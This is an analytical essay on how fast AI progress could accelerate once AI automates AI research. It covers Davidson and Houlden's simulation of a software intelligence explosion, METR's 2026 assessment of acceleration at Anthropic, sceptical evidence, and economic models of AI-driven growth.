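In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. They assume that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. They also assume that computing power stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

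One of the simulation's four uncertain inputs is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as the AI researchers start work. In a survey of five human researchers, overall estimates implied a speed-up of about 10 times, while estimates for separate sources of improvement implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure, a median of 8, because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

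Another input is the return to research, r, which they set at their central estimate of 1.2. The ceiling is 6 to 16 factors of ten away, which they treat as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The last input, which they call p (not the growth exponent), measures how much extra labour speeds up research. Its median of 0.3 means that doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. It is low partly because researchers duplicate one another's work and partly because progress also depends on computing power for experiments.

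Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With the median inputs, the first doubling takes about 11 days instead of three months, and the next takes about 3 per cent less time. But r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress then slows. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for almost three-quarters of the doublings.

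Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to increased computing power. If computing power stays fixed, software has to advance twice as fast as before to keep total progress at its old pace. To fit ten years of total progress into one year, software has to advance 20 times as fast as before, on average.

They ran the simulation many times with randomly chosen inputs. They drew the speed-up, r and p from log-uniform distributions, in which a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Every distance to the ceiling from 6 to 16 was equally likely.

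| Total AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the chances of fitting three and ten years of progress into one year to 60 and 20 per cent, and advise readers to take no more than one digit seriously. Three years of progress is a lot, about as much as separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. But if growth counts as explosive only when it fits ten years into one, fewer than one in five runs are explosive. They do not expect thirty years of progress in one year without a major new paradigm, since it would require about thirty factors of ten of improvement.

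The next table shows how many years of total progress the model's equations produce in the first year when one input changes and the others stay at their medians. With every input at its median, the result is about 4.4 years.

| Input | Low and high values | Progress at the low value | Progress at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 0.4 and 3.6 | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Initial speed-up | 2 and 32 | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
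| Years of progress to the ceiling | 6 and 16 | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Effect of extra labour, p | 0.15 and 0.6 | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The return to research, r, matters most. With r at its median, even a 32-fold initial speed-up does not produce ten years of progress in the first year. A distant ceiling makes little difference on its own, but a close one can rule out the most extreme results. In 40 per cent of the runs, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so no combination of the other inputs could produce that much.

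### Criticisms and revisions

Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. In the first, AI must use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, so that training keeps up with the faster pace. This hardly affected the results. In the second, AI takes over research gradually over five years. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32 per cent, presumably because this version starts earlier, when more improvements are left to find, and so uses a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

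Commenters on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* criticised its estimates of the ceiling most heavily. The estimate of how far AI could surpass human learning multiplies seven guesses. For example, the brain may get far too little experience for its size, and correcting this could give a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better learning material might give 3 to 300 times, and fundamentally better learning algorithms 3 to 30. One reader asked why the last figure was not 300 or three million. Davidson admitted that it was especially ungrounded and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed. He had asked various people to guess the size of the gains, then asked others to review the answers.

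Another reader noticed that the upper guesses multiply to 14 factors of ten, not the 12 in the original text. Davidson corrected the figure but kept the 10 used in the simulation, which he had already lowered in case some of the guesses overlapped. When he reran the model with 16, the chance of three years of progress in one barely changed. The chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points, so this more dramatic forecast depends heavily on the weakest evidence.

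History gives some reason to doubt the higher ceilings. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden could find was about a hundredfold in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. But that gain measures how much less computing power developers need to reproduce an old ability, and there may be more room to gain new abilities from the same computing power. A LessWrong commenter also pointed to a much larger gain over a longer period, a roughly 100-million-fold fall in the cost of transistors between 1969 and 2005.

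Another objection is that the model treats data as part of software, although AI researchers cannot find another internet's worth of data. Davidson agreed that this was one of its biggest weaknesses. The model also assumes that labour can replace computing power fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. A lower elasticity would make progress stall sooner. Ho and Whitfill criticise this line of research for relying on the semi-endogenous growth model.

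Other omissions may make the model underestimate progress. Computing power would probably keep growing during an explosion, and Davidson thought this might make its later stages two to three times as fast. The model also converts smarter researchers into an equivalent number of ordinary ones, which may understate what a greatly superhuman researcher could discover. The simulation is useful for showing what follows from a set of assumptions. It strongly supports the claim that a few years of progress could fit into one, but the 20 per cent figure for ten years of progress in one is closer to an informed guess.

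### Does a distant ceiling matter?

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that Good's idea was more about how an explosion starts than where it ends. If AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, people would face most of the same dangers whether growth then stopped or continued for centuries.

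Sceptics can accept this and argue that the ceiling is much closer. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a limit set by the resources of the universe would come "a bit too late for us". But it predicts that limits will take effect within about a factor of ten of the human level of knowledge, largely because Moore's law is slowing. It quotes Intel's chief executive, who said in 2015 that the time between chip generations had grown from two years to about two and a half.

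That evidence does not support a ceiling near the human level. A longer interval between generations slows progress but doesn't end it, and better software can improve AI on existing chips. It would also be a coincidence if machines reached their limit at the human level, because human brains have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and people have only a few decades to learn.

Ceilings in data or in current methods are a more serious possibility. If the writers at Epoch AI are right that a software explosion would stall after a tenfold gain at most, software alone would bring at most about a year's worth of progress at the recent pace, which would not be an explosion. A ceiling this close would be much more likely to affect the next few years than Landauer's limit or the number of atoms in the galaxy, but a new source of data or a new kind of algorithm could raise it.

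Progress could slow long before AI reaches a distant ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude away, but progress begins to slow after fewer than two because they assume that returns fall steadily along the way. They acknowledge that returns could instead fall much sooner, or stay high until AI has almost reached the ceiling. The height of the ceiling therefore matters less in the first years of an explosion than how quickly research gets harder.

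## Is AI progress now accelerating, steady or flattening?

The pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, has probably about doubled. The evidence of a speedup across the industry is weaker, but there is no clear sign of a slowdown on tasks that a computer can grade. AI can make research faster without being able to keep making it faster, so a doubled pace doesn't mean that AI progress has begun to accelerate by itself.

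### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to.

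METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and AI progress depends on growing computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

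The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The table shows how much the estimate depends on such choices.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
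|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is harder to explain. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In that case, some of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

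In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd raised this possibility in spring 2026, when only one model, Claude Mythos Preview, seemed to be ahead of the trend. Todd also suggested that the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusual amount and could not do so again. METR's later evidence weakens both explanations. Several newer models also scored well, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. METR is also confident that training compute did not start growing faster, though it has not ruled out catching up.

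Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

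The redactions are a good reason for caution about the exact figure, but there is little sign that METR was repeating what Anthropic wanted to hear. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

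### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and other causes for about 0.2. METR calls this judgement very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

In the interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason. The staff use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

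*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published later, on 4 December 2026, supports METR's conclusion about computing power. In it, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. So the gains probably came more from better methods than from larger training runs. This does not show that AI found those methods, and Kaplan still described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

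### Doubled speed and self-sustaining acceleration

In a simple growth model, AI progress can double in speed without accelerating further. Suppose that hiring people and buying computers would alone make AI improve at a rate g₀. Better AI also helps with research, and this help adds m percentage points of growth for every point of total growth. The total growth rate is then g = g₀ + mg, which rearranges to g = g₀/(1 − m).

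In this model, m is the strength of the feedback loop. If m is below 1, growth speeds up but eventually settles at a steady rate, which lasts only as long as the company keeps adding people and computers. If m is 1 or more, the formula no longer gives a steady rate, and above 1 the acceleration can sustain itself.

| Strength of feedback, m | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
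| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

If METR's figures are right, AI has raised Anthropic's pace from about 1.2 to 1.9 times the old one, a factor of 1.6. This requires an m of only about 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's help with research grows by 9 per cent per index point, against a threshold of 15 per cent. That corresponds to an m of about 0.6 and would eventually multiply the pace by 2.5, which is within METR's range. A doubled pace is therefore about what we should expect from a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself.

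The doubled pace is also compatible with a much stronger loop. The model gives the pace growth eventually reaches, and Anthropic may not have reached it yet. If m were already above 1, the pace would pass through 1.9 as it rose. METR's main estimate compares average growth before and after October 2025, so it doesn't show whether the pace rose once or has begun a continuing rise.

The last row of the table matters for whether limited growth can be explosive. If m were 0.9, each year would eventually bring as much progress as people and computers would make in ten years without feedback, even though the loop would still be too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Small differences in m also have large effects when m is this high. Raising m from 0.1 to 0.2 makes progress about 12 per cent faster, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 makes progress twice as fast.

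METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it concluded that even faster acceleration was a significant risk. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it was not confident in its final view. Even if no bottleneck stops progress, one could still hold the pace to two or three times the old one.

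### Anthropic's other figures

Several of Anthropic's own figures suggest a far larger speed-up than METR found. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as before AI coding tools. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware reports on a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

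Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in code implies that AI coding tools have more than doubled what each researcher at Anthropic achieves. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. For example, if coding has a weight of one-third in research, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else is 1, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If half of the extra code were padding, the gain would be about 1.6-fold.

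Survey estimates are even higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, though The Decoder reports that the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

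Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the fourfold claim, taken literally, means AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. The AI safety organisation considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. It also considered the Slack polls very weak evidence.

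The survey answers could be accurate and still be compatible with METR's estimate. If about 45 per cent of a project's time went on waiting for training runs and other steps that staff could not speed up, doing the rest 12 times as fast would make the whole project go only twice as fast. The surveys are some evidence that AI help is growing quickly, but they are a poor guide to the pace of the whole company.

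### The sceptical case

Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from work that a computer cannot mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

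Reinforcement learning helps explain the difference. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction than to mathematics or programming, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR's estimate for Anthropic also relies on well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on less clearly defined work.

Newer models have not closed this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees. These models are newer than METR's assessment, so old technology does not explain the failures. However, the test measured how good the models are, not how fast they are improving.

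In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also cited tasks from inside OpenAI, on which AI reached an 80 per cent success rate only when the work would take a person about 15 minutes or less.

The 15-minute figure is lower than METR's better-known time horizons partly because it uses a stricter success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on METR's tasks was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. OpenAI's staff may also give AI vaguer and harder tasks as it improves, which would keep the success rate down.

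If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger, as Naam estimates, m is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should eventually make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster. METR's central figures imply a gain of about 60 per cent, so Naam's estimate now looks too low for Anthropic. He wrote before METR published its assessment and before Anthropic had finished training the newest model it covered. His estimate would still be reasonable if the true acceleration were near the bottom of METR's range, or if AI were responsible for much less than 80 per cent of that acceleration.

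Naam added a stronger argument in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could do with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. These figures measure real work over several months, so they bear directly on the rate of progress. But they come mainly from OpenAI, and Naam used little if any data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable figures. Anthropic's benchmark scores could be rising twice as fast as before while the usefulness of AI at OpenAI rises much more slowly.

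Discoveries provide a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks or employees' opinions. According to METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records in August 2026 for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Their data stop before the autumn's results in mathematics. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) describes a rapid series of other proofs. These results are hard to reconcile with a general flattening of AI capability. But computers can check proofs, so the sceptics would expect AI to do best in subjects like mathematics.

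### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise

Progress could be on an S-curve without visibly slowing. When logistic growth has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only about 10 per cent below the exponential it seemed to be following. METR's measurements are far less precise than that. Its upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was more than 20 hours, over four times the central estimate.

Even at its midpoint, a logistic curve is at half the level of the exponential it initially resembles. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so if it were following a logistic curve, an exponential forecast would be only about four months too early at the midpoint. At 90 per cent of the ceiling, the forecast would be about 13 months too early.

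Early data are also of very little use for estimating the height of the ceiling. Suppose one quantity can grow to 100 times its starting level and another to 1,000 times, and both start growing at the same rate. When an exponential with that starting rate would have grown tenfold, the first has grown about 9.2-fold and the second 9.9-fold. Measurements too imprecise to detect that 8 per cent difference fit both curves, though one ceiling is ten times as high as the other.

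In early 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the Wharton School fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. Their curve was steepest in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out. A symmetrical S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so a midpoint near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes implies a ceiling of roughly four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 had passed this level by the end of 2025, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The fit therefore failed as a forecast within months, consistent with the paper's own warning that such forecasts are fragile.

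When there is no specific reason to expect a bend, Scott Alexander assumes by default that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Such a rule assumes that we are equally likely to be observing the trend at any point in its life. There is then a 50 per cent chance that it will continue for longer than it has so far, including a 25 per cent chance that it will continue for more than three times as long. There is also a 25 per cent chance that it will end before it has lasted another third of its present age.

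The rule's record in individual cases is erratic. Moore's law held from 1971 until around 2014. In 1980 the rule would have predicted that Moore's law would last until 1989, which was about 25 years too early, and in 1992 it would have predicted 2013, which was nearly right. Airspeed records began in 1906, so in 1970 the rule would have predicted that they would keep rising until 2034, but the last rise came in 1976. Von Foerster's law of population growth fitted 2,000 years of estimates but broke down almost as soon as he published it.

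For AI, the answer also depends on which trend we choose. METR's series of time horizons starts with GPT-2 in February 2019, so it is nearly eight years old and, by Alexander's default, we should expect exponential growth to continue until about 2034. Anthropic's faster pace is only a year old, so we should expect it to last one more year. The default is a good answer to people who expect a slowdown soon merely because every exponential ends, but it is much too imprecise to predict whether an explosion is coming. We can do better because we know something about what drives AI progress.

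*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives a reason to expect slower growth. It estimates that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power, so the post predicted that growth in the time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results still showed exponential growth, but this does not rule out a slowdown, because growth can remain exponential at a lower rate.

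An earlier analysis by Epoch AI supports the view that a new method can cause a temporary acceleration. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit, which is a better test than how closely it matches the data it was fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. But the analysis doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, and the gains from reasoning models may follow an S-curve of their own.

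### Forecasters bring their dates forward

METR's assessment surprised many people who study AI progress closely. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised and changed his views only slightly.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts much more. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task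 before 2028.

Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research is done by AI. On this extrapolation, Claude would be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

These forecasts don't independently confirm METR's result. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, and Todd's figures also come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, or the last tasks are much harder to automate, all the forecasts could be too early for the same reason. The direction of the changes is still informative, since people who had expected AI to have a small effect in 2026 had to raise their estimates.

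### Measurements that could decide between them

The next year of data should help distinguish between a one-time jump, self-sustaining acceleration and an approaching ceiling. The table shows what we would expect to see in each case.

| Measurement | Single step up | Self-sustaining acceleration | Approaching ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the capabilities index | Stays at about twice the old pace | Keeps getting faster without extra people or computers | Slows, even on difficult new tests |
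| Research help from each new model | Stays about the same, or grows too little to offset harder ideas | Grows more than enough to offset harder ideas | Shrinks |
| Progress in each generation | Little change in size or timing | Larger steps, shorter generations or both | Smaller steps or longer generations |
| Open-ended research tasks | May remain a weakness | AI takes over more of them | AI stops improving at them |

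The condition about people and computers in the first row is essential because Anthropic is hiring staff and buying computing power, so its progress could keep accelerating even with an m below 1. Outsiders would need figures for staff, computing power and algorithmic progress to separate the causes, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. OpenAI has published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed that other companies do the same. Perplexity does not depend on a fixed list of tasks that models can exhaust. But it has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and useful improvements near that floor could look small.

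The timing of generations would be easier to report. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The company may have developed them in parallel, so each generation could have taken longer than the month or so these dates suggest. We would need to know when each model became available to staff, how much it contributed to the next one and how large the improvement was.

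Randomised trials could measure the strength of the feedback loop more directly than surveys. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

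A 1.8-fold gain across all AI research would reach the threshold of 15 per cent per point on the capabilities index only if Fable 5 scored no more than about four points above Opus 4.6. If the difference were seven points, the gain would be about 9 per cent per point, the same as the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. But METR's pilot used one task with a clear numerical goal, and most research is less clearly defined. Repeating the experiment with each new model, on tasks that include choosing what to investigate, would show whether AI's help is growing fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of research.

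## Would the rest of the world change as fast as AI?

AI could improve explosively while hospitals, factories and governments changed at close to their usual pace. AI research happens mostly on computers, which can check many of its results within hours or days. Most other work involves people, materials or laws that do not speed up when software does.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues call a capability narrow if it helps improve AI algorithms and broad if it helps produce economic output. The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion needs only narrow capabilities. An AI system that is good at speeding up training programs can help build a better successor, even if neither system could manage a building site.

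The acceleration can spread beyond AI only if better algorithms also keep raising AI's broad capabilities. Suppose the first tenfold gain in software efficiency makes AI 50 per cent more useful in the wider economy, the second adds 25 per cent, the third 12.5 per cent, and so on. AI would never become more than about 2.4 times as useful as it was at the start, however fast the software improved.

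The economists think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while practical work may require data that nobody has collected. A narrow acceleration would probably reach mathematics, programming and games as well, because answers in those fields are easy to check. It might solve old mathematical puzzles and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier subjects progress slowly.

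The two kinds of capability are more closely related than this suggests. An AI system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn on the job from very few examples. That would quickly make it more useful almost everywhere, so a narrow acceleration could become a broad one.

### Copied workers and reinvested output

The economic case for explosive growth assumes that AI can replace human workers in most jobs. Today, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to use them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what happens when machines can do the work themselves. In the simplest case, output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A and B are their productivities. Machines can then build more machines even if the human population doesn't grow.

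Suppose that each year a robot produces goods worth its own price, its owner spends 40 per cent of that income on new robots, and 10 per cent of robots wear out. The number of robots then grows by 30 per cent a year, and so does output once robots do most of the work. If the robots also become more productive, the growth rate keeps rising.

Whether this could happen soon depends on the price of an artificial worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it at about $15,000, assuming that software could match the efficiency of the human brain and that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, their model gives growth above 30 per cent a year if the economy invests at least 20 per cent of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the price rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that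 fast. But they cite a trend of hardware prices halving every two and a half years, which would bring the price back down to $15,000 in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

Automated research strengthens the case for accelerating growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort raises productivity in the US economy by only about a third of a doubling. That return is too low to sustain acceleration by itself. But in an economy with artificial workers, doubling all the machines and workers doubles output, and the larger research effort adds another third of a doubling. Twice the inputs produce more than twice the output, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting much harder to find.

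Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, but automating research alone might not. An AI company that automated its own laboratory would therefore affect the economy less than automating production would. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

### Land, laws and habits

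Robots need land, metals and energy, which nobody can copy. But Trammell and Korinek say that natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. They model land as an input that always receives the same share of income. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and capital receives a third of income, output grows by 1.5 per cent a year with a fixed workforce. If machines replace labour and land receives 5 per cent, output grows by 20 per cent a year, about 13 times as fast. Land still prevents the growth rate from rising for ever.

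That answer depends on land's share staying small. If machines cannot make up for a shortage of land or energy, the share rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually stalls. But stalling could take a long time. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Even if energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take more than thirty years to match that rate.

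Governments could also slow growth by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision of AI in hospitals and courts, or using copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have to keep cooperating despite strong reasons to cheat, even as training got steadily cheaper. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers still took workers, machines and blueprints abroad.

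The English example is about keeping a technology inside a country, but a rule that a doctor must approve every prescription needs no foreign cooperation and could last for decades. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such obstacles probably could not stop automation everywhere, but they could easily make it take longer.

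The length of that period matters because a large gain in output is explosive only if it arrives quickly. Firms may take years to reorganise their work, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually make it profitable to replace workers if machines can do their jobs at some price, however high, but we can't infer from this when that will happen. A better reason to expect fast adoption is that an AI system that can do a whole job could also help a firm reorganise, which earlier machines could not.

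### Weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production, like a chain, is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the historical evidence behind this argument. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and a 100-million-fold increase in computing power did not change that long-run rate, though growth might have slowed without them.

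Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. If those tasks now account for a share s of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). They set σ at 0.3, which means that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

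| Share of spending on the automated tasks | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Free and unlimited software would raise output by about 1 per cent. Automating half of all human work would raise it by 19 per cent, which would fall short of the 30 per cent threshold even if the whole gain came in one year.

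In these figures, displaced workers stay idle. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation but move all the freed workers and equipment to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90 per cent of tasks raises output tenfold if the freed workers and equipment stay idle, and 100-fold if they move. In the example of automating half of all labour, moving them raises the gain from 19 to 78 per cent. The higher figures are too optimistic because a displaced programmer cannot immediately rewire a house, but the lower ones are too pessimistic because they leave out everyone who does change jobs.

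Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation producing ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. If some tasks do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which they assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

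The simulations give precise dates, but the historical estimates behind them are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main analysis, machines in American business improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

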